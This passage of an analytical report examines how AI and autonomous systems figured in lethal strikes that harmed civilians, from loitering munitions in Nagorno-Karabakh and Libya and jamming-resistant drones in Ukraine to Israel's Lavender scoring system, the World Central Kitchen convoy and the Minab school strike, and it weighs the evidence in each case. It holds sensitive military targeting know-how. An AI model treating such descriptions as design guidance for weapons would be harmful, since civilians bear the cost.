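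One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten people who died in the Kabul strike of August 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This is hard to believe, because the analysts' main mistake was misidentifying the driver, which object detection could not have corrected. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" and that a machine can't be worse than a human. However, the machine did worse than humans on the one task for which the Pentagon's figures allow a comparison.

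People told Manson that the new platforms could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data, which lets investigators trace how a decision was made. A commander who wanted to know why a van or a parked car was targeted could look up what the software had marked, when, and who accepted the result. If Central Command has such a record for the strike that killed al-Rawi, it did not use it to answer Airwars.

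## Loitering munitions in Nagorno-Karabakh and drones that choose their own targets

Project Maven's software marks objects, and people then decide whether to attack. A loitering munition carries the sensor and the warhead in one aircraft, so its manufacturer can leave that decision to software. These weapons became widely known in autumn 2020, when Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside its internationally recognised borders. Armenian forces had held the region since the 1990s. In 44 days Azerbaijan won back much of the territory with Israeli loitering munitions, Turkish armed drones and a lot of ordinary artillery. The war killed more than 5,000 soldiers and about 150 civilians.

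### What the drones did and what their operators decided

The Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, was the best-known loitering munition in Azerbaijan's arsenal. A crew launches it from a canister, and it flies on autopilot to an area, where it circles for hours. It sends video to an operator, who finds and selects a target. The Harop then tracks the target and dives into it unless the operator calls off the attack, for example because a bus has pulled up alongside.

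Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertise most of them as working in roughly this way. They found references to AI for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. But they doubt that a person in the loop always has much control. Operators may be authorising attacks on targets the system has already designated, and may know little about the place beyond what the sensor shows.

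The older Harpy, from the same company, was designed to destroy air defences, and it homes on radar signals instead of sending pictures to an operator. It compares the signals it receives with a stored list, and when it finds a match, it dives at the source. People choose the area and the list before launch, but nobody has to approve the particular radar it attacks. Many experts therefore call the Harpy an autonomous weapon, although Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any army has used it in that mode.

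A radar signal is stronger evidence of a military target than the shape of a van, because civilians rarely operate air-defence radars. But a matching signal can't be used to tell whether civilians are near the antenna. The Harop can reportedly home in on radars too, and no public record shows which mode Azerbaijani crews used for each launch. An operator chooses the target when the Harop attacks using its camera, but this may not have been the case for every Harop fired in the war.

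The Bayraktar TB2 is a reusable Turkish aircraft that drops small guided bombs. It can take off, follow a route and land by itself, and its camera can keep an object in the frame. The crew on the ground find the target, judge what it is and mark it with a laser, and the bomb steers towards the reflected light.

### The four incidents that people linked to drones

Investigators from Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International visited the region during the war or soon after it, as did a joint team from International Partnership for Human Rights (IPHR), based in Brussels, and Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian group that documents war crimes. Their findings include four incidents in which someone connected a drone with harm to civilians or an attack on medical workers. The investigators did not firmly establish in any of the four that a drone had fired the weapon.

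The first happened early on 27 September in the town of Martuni. Anahit Gevorgyan was waiting outside her home with her children while her husband fetched the bus he drove for a living. She told researchers for Amnesty International's *In the Line of Fire* (2021) that a drone struck and she fainted. Her eight-year-old daughter, Victoria, died of head and chest wounds. Gevorgyan and her two-year-old son, Artsvik, were injured.

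Witnesses said drones were hovering overhead, and Armenian soldiers shot one down about 100 metres from the house, although it is unclear when. But a neighbour counted 12 strikes in four minutes and said the first was a Grad, an unguided artillery rocket. Amnesty International could not establish what had hit the family. Human Rights Watch's *Lessons of War* (2021) attributes Victoria's death to a shell and gives her age as nine. *When Embers Burst into Flames* (IPHR and Truth Hounds, 2021) attributes that day's deaths in Martuni to Grad rockets, including the death of a nine-year-old girl who was probably Victoria.

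The rocket is the more likely explanation. A salvo of rockets fits the neighbour's account much better than a drone does, and IPHR and Truth Hounds found the remains of a Grad rocket elsewhere in the town. Gevorgyan still had good reason to connect the explosion with a drone she could see or hear beforehand. IPHR and Truth Hounds concluded that the attack was indiscriminate because the nearest military target was about a kilometre outside Martuni. Amnesty International could not say whether there was a target near the house, but satellite images showed Armenian military vehicles dug in at Martuni.

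The second incident was an attack on Vardenis, a town in Armenia, on 29 September. Armenia's foreign ministry reported a civilian casualty from what Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty described as an "artillery-and-drone attack". IPHR and Truth Hounds cite this account in their chronology but did not investigate the casualty. The account does not show whether the drone or the artillery caused the harm. Azerbaijan said it was answering fire from an Armenian artillery unit at Vardenis, which Armenia denied. If the unit was there, Azerbaijan had a military target nearby.

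On 8 October, guided weapons twice hit the Ghazanchetsots Cathedral in Shushi (Shusha in Azerbaijani). Journalists had come to film the damage from the first strike, and the second injured two or three of them (IPHR and Truth Hounds give both figures). Some witnesses said an Azerbaijani drone had flown over shortly beforehand. Residents had reported aeroplanes before the first strike, and the investigators did not establish what kind of aircraft, if any, had fired. The drone may have carried the weapon, observed for another aircraft or had nothing to do with the attack.

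Witnesses saw no soldiers or military equipment at the cathedral. Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan* (2020), which investigated the two strikes, concluded that the attackers had probably hit the cathedral on purpose, citing the weapon fragments and the lack of any sign of military use. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, told the BBC that the attack might have been a mistake or an Armenian provocation.

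As in Kabul, an accurate hit does not show what the attackers believed they were hitting. But a cathedral is much harder to mistake for a military target than a white Corolla, and the attackers had hours between the strikes to notice what they had hit. Aliyev suggested that the attackers hit the cathedral by mistake, but that account would also have to explain the second strike.

The fourth incident is the most likely to have been a drone attack. In late October, near the town of Chartar, three ambulances marked with red crosses set out one after another to collect wounded Armenian soldiers, but none arrived. One witness attributed the attack to a suspected TB2 drone. IPHR and Truth Hounds give no number of dead or injured, so it is uncertain whether any civilian was hurt. The front line was less than five kilometres away, so there were probably military targets in the area, but the law protects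 ambulances even when they belong to an army and are carrying soldiers.

The investigators judged that the attack appeared deliberate and called for a full inquiry. Three hits in succession make an accident less likely, but a drone crew could have mistaken vehicles hurrying towards the front for military transport, especially on a thermal camera, which may not show a painted cross. The identification of the drone as a TB2 is also weakly supported. TB2s usually fly several kilometres up, where a person on the ground would struggle to recognise one, and the investigators mention no bomb fragments.

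This case was also separate from the killing of a military doctor in an ambulance on 28 September, which Human Rights Watch (2021) documented. The attackers in that incident used guns.

### Rockets, missiles and cluster munitions

Weapons that could not recognise targets killed far more civilians than drones did. Amnesty International investigated Azerbaijani strikes that killed 11 civilians. A witness blamed a drone for only one of these deaths, Victoria Gevorgyan's, and most of the others involved rockets or missiles. In Martakert, a Grad rocket struck a building opposite a family's fruit and vegetable shop and killed three members of the family.

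Armenian strikes killed more civilians than Azerbaijani ones. Human Rights Watch (2020) cites an official Azerbaijani count of 98 dead and 414 wounded. A Scud ballistic missile killed 21 people in Ganja on 17 October. On 28 October, a rocket carrying 72 small bombs hit a busy roundabout in Barda and killed 21 more.

The Scud's circular error probable is about 1,000 metres, which means that half of the missiles can be expected to land farther than that from the aimpoint, even if the crew identify their target perfectly. Amnesty International found military lorries several hundred metres from one impact in Ganja, and military aircraft had used the city's airport, so Armenian forces may have had a real target in mind. Firing such an inaccurate missile into a city was still unlawful, and better target recognition would not have helped the people it hit.

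Drones may still have contributed to some rocket attacks by watching the target area. On 1 October a group of journalists, some with vehicles marked "PRESS", gathered in the centre of Martuni. A witness saw an Azerbaijani surveillance drone pass overhead, and then Grad rockets began to land. The attack killed a 28-year-old local man, Grisha Narinyan, who was with the journalists, and seriously wounded two French reporters. IPHR and Truth Hounds put the death toll at three.

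They argue that Azerbaijani forces must have known there were no military targets in the town because their drones flew over it throughout the war. The flights are reasonable evidence of what the forces could have found out, but weaker evidence of what the rocket crew knew, because no public record shows who was watching the drone's video or what they told the artillery. The officers who approved the strikes in Uruzgan and Kunduz also lacked information that someone watching a screen had noticed.

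How investigators identify a weapon can change what they conclude about intent. On 28 October a strike damaged the new maternity ward of a hospital in Stepanakert, the region's main city. IPHR and Truth Hounds reported the remains of a LORA, an Israeli guided missile that should land within about 10 metres of its aimpoint half of the time, and inferred that the attack was deliberate. Human Rights Watch found part of an unguided Smerch rocket on a ledge of the same ward and called the attack indiscriminate. Since investigators with fragments to examine could disagree about the type of a large missile, outsiders should be cautious about a TB2 that one person thought they saw.

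### No documented automated misidentification

None of these investigations shows that software mistook a civilian for a military target. The investigators had craters, fragments, satellite images and witnesses, but no video from the attackers and no account of how Azerbaijani crews chose their targets. Hikmet Hajiyev, an adviser to Aliyev, told the BBC, "We are very accurate in our target selection using precision guided munitions." This general denial did not explain any particular strike. All four incidents therefore belong at the first level of the scale, where no AI is known to have played a part.

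The investigations also don't show that drones were safe for civilians. Amnesty looked into only a fraction of the Armenian civilian deaths, and a drone's small warhead leaves less behind than a Grad rocket, whose motor often sticks out of the ground for weeks. Azerbaijan captured some of the most heavily contested towns, including Shushi and Hadrut, which made it harder to interview residents where they had lived. Drones also hit many soldiers. A wounded Armenian conscript told IPHR and Truth Hounds about a drone strike on his army convoy, an ordinary military target. The evidence shows only that drones were prominent in the war, and that investigators traced few civilian casualties to them and none to automatic target selection.

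### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The claim that a weapon had chosen its own human targets came instead from Libya. In spring 2020, Turkish-backed forces loyal to the UN-recognised government in Tripoli drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described the retreat in its final report of March 2021. The report's passage on the Kargu-2, a small rotor-driven loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, led to headlines about the first autonomous killing.

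The panel wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

These sentences establish less than the headlines suggested. The panel did not give the date or place of any attack by a Kargu-2, or name anyone it had killed. The passage lists several kinds of drone, joined by "or", so readers cannot tell which kind hit which convoy. It is also unclear whether an operator was involved, because "remotely engaged" suggests one was and "programmed to attack" suggests that none was needed. The panel did not say how it knew which mode the crews had used, or whether it had recovered data from any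 munition.

The panel's task helps to explain the gaps in its report. To show that someone had broken the arms embargo, it needed to establish that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya, not how the drone's software behaved in combat. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had been accused of selling killer robots and had an obvious interest in denying it, but the panel had published nothing that would prove him wrong.

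The passage describes attacks on Haftar's troops and their convoys and mentions no civilian victims, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that autonomous weapons endanger civilians. Even if a Kargu-2 did select one of those convoys by itself, the convoy may have been the target its users intended. Libya fits the fourth level of the scale only as a disputed report that a weapon selected targets, not as a documented misidentification.

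### Why jamming encourages on-board selection

The war in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to build what the panel described. Most small attack drones depend on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. A jammer drowns out this link with noise on the same frequencies, and hills and buildings can block it as the drone descends. The pilot therefore tends to lose contact near the target, when steering matters most.

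Developers first dealt with this by automating the end of the flight. The pilot selects a vehicle while the picture is still clear, and the software follows that patch of the image until impact, even if the drone loses its link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for those under manual control. At those rates, an army can use several fewer drones, and expose fewer pilots, for every target it destroys.

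When a drone follows an object a person has chosen, the person has selected the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the scene will usually have changed little since the pilot last saw it. But if jamming cuts the link five kilometres out, the drone still has three minutes to fly, and the pilot may not have found a target yet. The crew can accept that the drone is lost, give it a fixed location to hit, or let its software search for something that looks like a target.

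In the last case, the software must make the positive identification itself. It is subject to all the errors that image classifiers make, and it cannot contact anyone to confirm whose lorry it has detected.

Satellite navigation is just as easy to jam, so developers have also given drones software that navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images. The same camera and processor can often be used to navigate, to follow a chosen object and to find a new one, which makes it hard to work out from the wreckage what a drone was doing.

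### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. The drone itself reportedly chose the station as its target. If that is correct, the case goes well beyond the one in Libya, because it links a drone's own choice of target to a particular object and civilian deaths.

Investigators can't tell from a crater whether a drone was autonomous, so they have to infer it from what is left of the drone. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined another Russian drone, the V2U, and found a small computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a processor that can run computer vision on board. The agency concluded that the V2U could search for and select targets. This finding shows only what the V2U can do and is not evidence about the drone that hit the petrol station.

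A powerful processor would be consistent with at least three other explanations. The drone might have used the processor only to navigate. A pilot might have selected the station over a working radio link and left the software to complete the dive. Or someone might have entered the station's coordinates before launch. A petrol station stays in one place and appears on ordinary maps, so a drone does not need to recognise one to hit it. A strike on a moving car far from any pilot's signal would be harder to explain without on-board selection.

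Stronger evidence would come from the drone's memory. A list of the objects its software was looking for, a log of the moment it locked on, or stored video with the station marked as a target would help to show whether the drone selected the station or only navigated to it. Radio recordings showing that nobody was in contact with the drone would also help. Without such evidence, the hardware can support only the claim that the drone was able to choose the station.

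Even proof of on-board selection would not settle whether this was a misidentification. If the software was set to find military fuel lorries and mistook the station, or a tanker parked there, for one, then three people died because of a false positive. But if its users had set it to find petrol stations, it identified the object correctly. The fault would then lie with the people who put civilian fuel stations on the target list, unless they had grounds to think this one was supplying the Russians' enemy. An army could also describe a deliberate attack as a software error, or its opponent could claim that a real error was intentional.

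The strike belongs at the fourth level of the scale, though only on the basis of reports. The victim and place are much clearer than in Libya, but in both cases people have mainly inferred what the weapon did from what it could do.

### Keeping a person in the decision

Some Ukrainian developers have automated most of the flight but left the choice of target to a person. The company Swarmer, for example, makes software that lets a group of drones divide up the work of an attack, but as of 2025 a person still chose the target and authorised the strike.

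There are practical reasons for this as well as legal and moral ones. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks and lorries, so a drone that identifies the model correctly may still attack its own side. Soldiers and civilians drive the same kinds of pickup near the front. When a drone hits a friendly crew, the units that buy it lose trust in its developer. A pilot who knows where those crews are can prevent some of these mistakes. A person can also notice things missing from the training data, such as a white flag or a queue of people waiting for bread.

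The opposing argument is that a drone that needs a person's permission to attack is useless when it loses contact with its operator. If the enemy lets drones choose their own targets and so has fewer failed attacks, an army that insists on a human decision will lose more of its own people. This is a serious objection for a country under invasion. It applies more to drones sent out to find their own targets than to software that only completes the final dive after a person has chosen the target.

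Some drones resist jamming without giving up human control by unspooling a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, but the pilot can see the target until impact.

Bode and Watts want states to agree on binding rules that would keep humans directly assessing each target. The rules would also ban the use of autonomous loitering munitions in populated areas and limit autonomous targeting to objects that are military by nature. A radar site or a tank would qualify, but a petrol station would not, even if soldiers sometimes filled up there, because somebody has to find out how people are using it before deciding that it is a target.

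## Gaza, from scored lists of people to the World Central Kitchen convoy

Israeli intelligence officers have described software that used phone records and other surveillance data to pick out people in Gaza as targets, often long before an aircraft took off. The war began on 7 October 2023, when an attack led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel. Israel responded with the heaviest bombing in Gaza's history.

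Most of the public information about Lavender comes from six anonymous officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham, a journalist based in Jerusalem, for the article *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024). The officers described three systems. Lavender scores people for likely membership of an armed group, the Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts officers when a listed person seems to be at home. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of their account.

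### How a person got onto Lavender's list

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted permission to kill a militant at home had to gather evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was there. Officers could do this for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October the military made every member of the military wing a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior members and didn't know who they were, so it turned to Lavender.

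Engineers first give the software data on people whom Israel already regards as members of the military wings of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and concluded that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, the software looks for characteristics that the known militants share, then looks for other people with those characteristics in a large population that nobody has labelled.

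Standard versions of this method work best when the known cases are a fair sample of all cases. That was unlikely here, because Israel knew the commanders best and wanted to find the foot soldiers. The labels were also doubtful. A source who had worked with Lavender's data team told Abraham that the examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who fight fires and rescue people from rubble. Software trained on their data will tend to mark other people who communicate like rescue workers.

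A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, suggests several of these characteristics, called features, for a "target machine", including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. Sariel does not mention Lavender, so these features only hint at Lavender's design. They would be poor signs of militancy in a war that drove 1.7 million people from their homes.

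Lavender combines the features into a score from 1 to 100 for almost everyone in Gaza. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said they lowered this threshold on days when they ran out of targets, because commanders "really shouted at us" for more. B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began marking police officers and civil defence staff.

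About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and judged that Lavender had identified about 90 percent of them correctly. The sources said the military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target. The only remaining check was for an officer to listen to the person's voice and make sure it was a man's, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

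The figure is one officer's estimate of one stage, and a separate calculation of civilian harm followed. But the content of the check matters more than its length, because if the marked person was a civilian man, hearing a man's voice would not reveal the mistake. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. In those cases the software might have scored the phone's owner correctly, and the military then bombed the man carrying the phone.

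### Buildings, homes and the people inside

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, came into use in 2021. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* cites seven current and former intelligence officials, who said the system combines huge amounts of data and recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said Israel once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 in a day. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, Israel attacked 15,000 targets, about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. These figures don't show how many targets the Gospel suggested or how many were wrong.

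In the war's first five days, 1,329 of 2,687 targets were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, universities and banks. Sources told +972 Magazine that these strikes were meant to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas, and that planners could always find a floor with some Hamas connection to justify them. If so, the planners knew what the buildings were and had not misidentified them. The air force's chief of staff maintained that all the attacks had a legitimate military target.

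Officers enter a list of names into "Where's Daddy?", which tracks those people's phones and sends an alert when one of them seems to have reached his family's house. The sources said the military attacked people at home because surveillance systems could easily link everyone in Gaza to a house, and junior fighters were harder to find anywhere else. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm how it works. It also warned that phone location data is not accurate enough to show that a particular person is in a particular place.

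An alert can also go out of date. One source told Abraham about a man who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were in the building. The software might have been right about who the man was and where he was that evening, but the attackers wrongly thought he was still there.

The military estimated how many civilians were in a house from its size and its pre-war list of residents, then reduced the number according to how many people had left the neighbourhood. If half had left, it counted a house with ten listed residents as holding five people. This might be reasonable as a district average, but any one house could be empty or full of displaced relatives. According to the sources, the military stopped watching houses to check the estimates, and it once bombed a building without knowing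 that several families were hiding there.

### What an error rate of 10 percent would mean

If 10 percent of a list of 37,000 people is wrong, 3,700 people are on it by mistake. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, made the same point in general terms when it wrote that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. (The 10 percent is the share of marked people who were wrong. As a share of Gaza's 2.3 million people, 3,700 is about one in 600.)

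The true number could be quite different. The sources did not give the exact sample size. If it was 300, chance alone could put the real error rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The list also grew when officers lowered the threshold. The people added had lower scores, so a larger share of them were probably civilians, and a sample checked at a higher threshold would not include them.

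It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham describes the 90 percent in one passage as accuracy about a person's "affiliation with Hamas", and in another as accuracy about membership of its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a traffic policeman could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian. If the checkers counted people like him as correct, more than 10 percent of the people Lavender marked were unlawful targets. The checkers also compared Lavender's results with other Israeli intelligence, which might contain the same mistakes.

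None of this gives a number of deaths. About 15,000 people, many of them women and children, died in Gaza in the first six weeks of the war, so most of the 37,000 people marked cannot have been among them. Some never triggered an alert, or lived in tall buildings that the military would not bomb for a junior militant. Others had left home before the bomb fell. The sources disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said the military bombed junior militants' homes en masse only in the first week or two. Others said approval to rely on Lavender came after about two weeks and the lists grew for some weeks after that.

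For junior targets, the military had also stopped checking whom it had killed. Officers moved on once they received a report that the building was destroyed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Such a process probably could not have worked without checks after strikes, because nobody would have learned that a dead man was a civilian.

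### Wrongly marked men and the families beside them

The software had not marked most of the civilians whom the officers describe killing. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. When a strike on a correctly identified member of Hamas's military wing also killed a family, the attackers had known that civilians were likely to be with him.

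An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the military bombed 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and 10 of the men marked as militants were civilians, the strikes would kill those 10 men, 100 of their relatives, and 900 relatives of the 90 men marked correctly. A perfect list would spare the first 110. The other 900 would still die, because officers had decided to attack militants at home and to accept that many civilian deaths.

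Lavender's accuracy therefore mattered less to the death toll than the rules for using it. But the software and the rules were connected, because officers could not have bombed the homes of thousands of junior militants without a quick way to find them. A fixed allowance for civilian deaths also saved time, because nobody had to weigh each man's importance against the harm to the people he lived with.

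### What the Israeli military says

In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to attack unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. It describes the Gospel as suggesting objects that an analyst might examine. The IDF says that, in both cases, an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians.

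Earlier statements from the military are hard to reconcile with this account. In its 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in the 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch examined, the Unit 8200 officer described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants and choosing a threshold, and said the tool had identified missile squad commanders in 2021. Both statements can be true only if that tool was not Lavender and was no longer in use, or if scoring people by resemblance doesn't count as prediction. In November 2023, a military spokesperson also said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

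The procedures the IDF cites are evidence of what it required, but they don't show how long analysts spent on each name. The officers' testimony is better evidence of practice, because they were describing their own work and several had little to gain from admitting to it. But six anonymous officers can't establish what every unit did, and they may have misunderstood parts of the process that other units handled.

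Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) weighs the two accounts and cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who consider the tools only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. That could be consistent with the officers' account, because if later staff examine the weapon and the likely civilian deaths but not the identification, the preliminary step determines who the target is. Records of the scores, the approvals and the time between them would settle much of the dispute, but the military has not released any.

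Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, so particular strikes are hard to classify. On 10 October 2023 a bomb hit an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood and killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. The strike resembles those the officers describe, but it came before the reported approval to rely on Lavender, and no public evidence shows that software suggested the man or the building as a target. It therefore belongs at the second level of the scale, like other Gaza strikes with named victims. If the officers are right, many strikes with unnamed victims belong at the third level, where a system's output led people to a particular target. According to Airwars, as of March 2026 Israel had never officially acknowledged killing civilians in an AI-assisted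 strike.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

New testimony appeared in September 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary named after the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to The National (2026), one man interviewed had helped develop Lavender and admitted that he was "uncomfortable". Another said that 20 civilian deaths became "a benchmark" for an attack on a suspected Hamas operative, and recalled approval for an attack expected to kill 500. The testimony supports the earlier reports about permitted civilian deaths more than the claims about Lavender's errors. It is also not fully independent of those reports, because Abraham made the film with Rachel Szor. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presents the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional, which is a different charge from misidentification.

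The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presented the opposing case in an interview about how the military uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage. Software could help do this if it had good information about who was in a building. The officers complained that the software relied on pre-war lists and that nobody checked the result.

Critics have challenged the legality and purpose of AI targeting as well as its error rate. Taylor Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, whom Kurz interviewed for *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), analysed Lavender and concluded that it violates the law of war. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that Israeli leaders already intended mass killing and that AI supplied the means. Ben Daniel recounts that two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin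 Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When the military chief replied that he didn't have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu said, "I don't care about targets."

The story supports the claim that leaders wanted more targets than people could supply. But it also suggests that the bombing might have been very heavy even without AI, since Netanyahu was prepared to bomb without approved targets. The 1,500 strikes in two days came before the reported approval to rely on Lavender's lists, although the Gospel was already in use.

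The share of civilians among the dead is disputed. By 23 November 2023, authorities in Gaza had counted 14,800 deaths, including about 10,000 women and children. The Israeli military then estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 armed militants, or 7 to 20 percent of that total, although the official count did not include some fighters buried in tunnels and under rubble. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that, as of May, listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by May, so about 83 percent of the dead were not among the named fighters.

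The military disputed those figures, and the 83 percent would include any fighters it had killed but not identified. Israeli officials have claimed that about 20,000 fighters have died, which would put the civilian share at 62 percent if the total is kept the same. The total itself is now less disputed. Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000 in January 2026, and the Health Ministry's count passed 72,000 the next month. But no estimate of the civilian share can be used to work out how often Lavender was wrong, because it combines wrongly marked men with relatives, neighbours and people who died in attacks unrelated to the list.

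### Three cars from Deir al-Balah

On 1 April 2024 the Israeli military killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen (WCK), a charity that was bringing food into Gaza by sea. The military admitted within days that it had misidentified them. That evening the team had accompanied aid lorries to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah, in central Gaza, and unloaded more than 100 tons of food. They then drove south in three cars, two of them armoured and marked with the charity's logo. WCK had coordinated the team's movements with the Israeli military.

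A drone attacked all three cars. The dead were Saifeddin Abutaha, a Palestinian; Lalzawmi Frankcom, an Australian; Damian Soból, from Poland; Jacob Flickinger, a citizen of the United States and Canada; and John Chapman, James Henderson and James Kirby, from Britain.

Yoav Har-Even, a retired major general, led the military's inquiry, which published its findings four days later. Before the unloading, the people watching the drone's video had seen a gunman on one of the lorries, and then a second. Officers tried to reach the charity's team by phone and failed. When the cars left the warehouse, a commander assumed that the gunmen were inside and belonged to Hamas. Someone watching the video also thought that a person getting into one of the cars was carrying a gun, but the object was probably a bag.

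The first of these observations was correct, since there was an armed man on a lorry, but he could have been a guard protecting the food from looters. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces who reviewed the strikes for the Australian government, found that local guards with the convoy appeared to have been armed. The inference that Hamas had taken over the convoy, and that its fighters had then moved into the cars, had much less evidence to support it. Once the watchers believed it, they could mistake a bag for a rifle, much as a computer bag had been mistaken for a bomb in Kabul.

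The officers directing the drone should have been able to identify the cars in two ways. WCK had given the military its plan, but the details had not reached those officers. In Kunduz, too, headquarters knew the protected site's location, but the aircraft did not have it. The charity had also put its logo on the cars' roofs, but the military said the drone's camera could not pick it out at night. The failure to pass on the plan was worse, because the plan would have identified the cars in any light.

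The drone hit the first car at about 23:09. According to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, some of the people in it survived and moved to the second car, which the drone hit about two minutes later. It hit the third about two minutes after that. The wrecks lay along more than two kilometres of road. The officers had time between strikes to ask why supposed fighters were driving away from an aid warehouse without shooting at anyone, but they continued the attack. The inquiry found that the strikes seriously violated the military's own procedures.

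The military dismissed a major and a reserve colonel and reprimanded three more senior commanders. WCK called this an important step but demanded an independent commission, saying the military could not credibly investigate its own failure. It pointed out that its staff had followed the agreed procedures and that the drone video showed no reason to fire on them. Andrés said the attackers had targeted the team "systematically, car by car".

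Three separate hits rule out a stray missile. They are weaker evidence that the attackers knew they were killing aid workers, because officers who believed Hamas fighters were in all three cars would have attacked them in the same order. Binskin concluded that the military had not knowingly targeted WCK and that confirmation bias had probably contributed to the mistake. His conclusion fits the sequence of observations better than a deliberate attack on the charity does, but it does not excuse the officers for firing on three cars because of two gunmen and a bag.

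The Israeli inquiry, Binskin and WCK's response do not attribute any role in the strikes to AI. In their accounts, people watched the video, misidentified the bag and chose the cars. The aircraft was reportedly a Hermes 450. Haaretz reported in 2026, citing internal military documents, that Israel had fitted its Hermes drones with software that detects and classifies targets, and had used it extensively in Gaza. No public evidence shows that this software was running on the drone that night or that it labelled anyone in the convoy, so the case belongs at the second level of the scale.

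## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that US Navy ships fire at coordinates planners chose beforehand. The error seems to have been in a database for about ten years, unlike in Kabul and Gaza, where people misjudged what they were watching on video.

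### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Iran at about 09:40 local time on a Saturday, which is a school day there. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the school's staff decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

Accounts differ on when the missiles hit. The provincial governor said 10:45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). But in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a father said the school called him at about 11:10 and the blast threw him backwards ten minutes later, as he waited at the front door. Airwars (2026) cites a teacher who put the first explosion at about 11:16 and a mother whom the school called at 11:08. The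 later time is more likely because several people remember it independently and phones record when calls come in.

Nasim Neyestani, a second-grade teacher, had started ringing parents herself, and 14 of her 22 pupils had already gone home. She took the other eight to the prayer room, which the administration thought was safer. A missile hit the room and killed her and all eight children.

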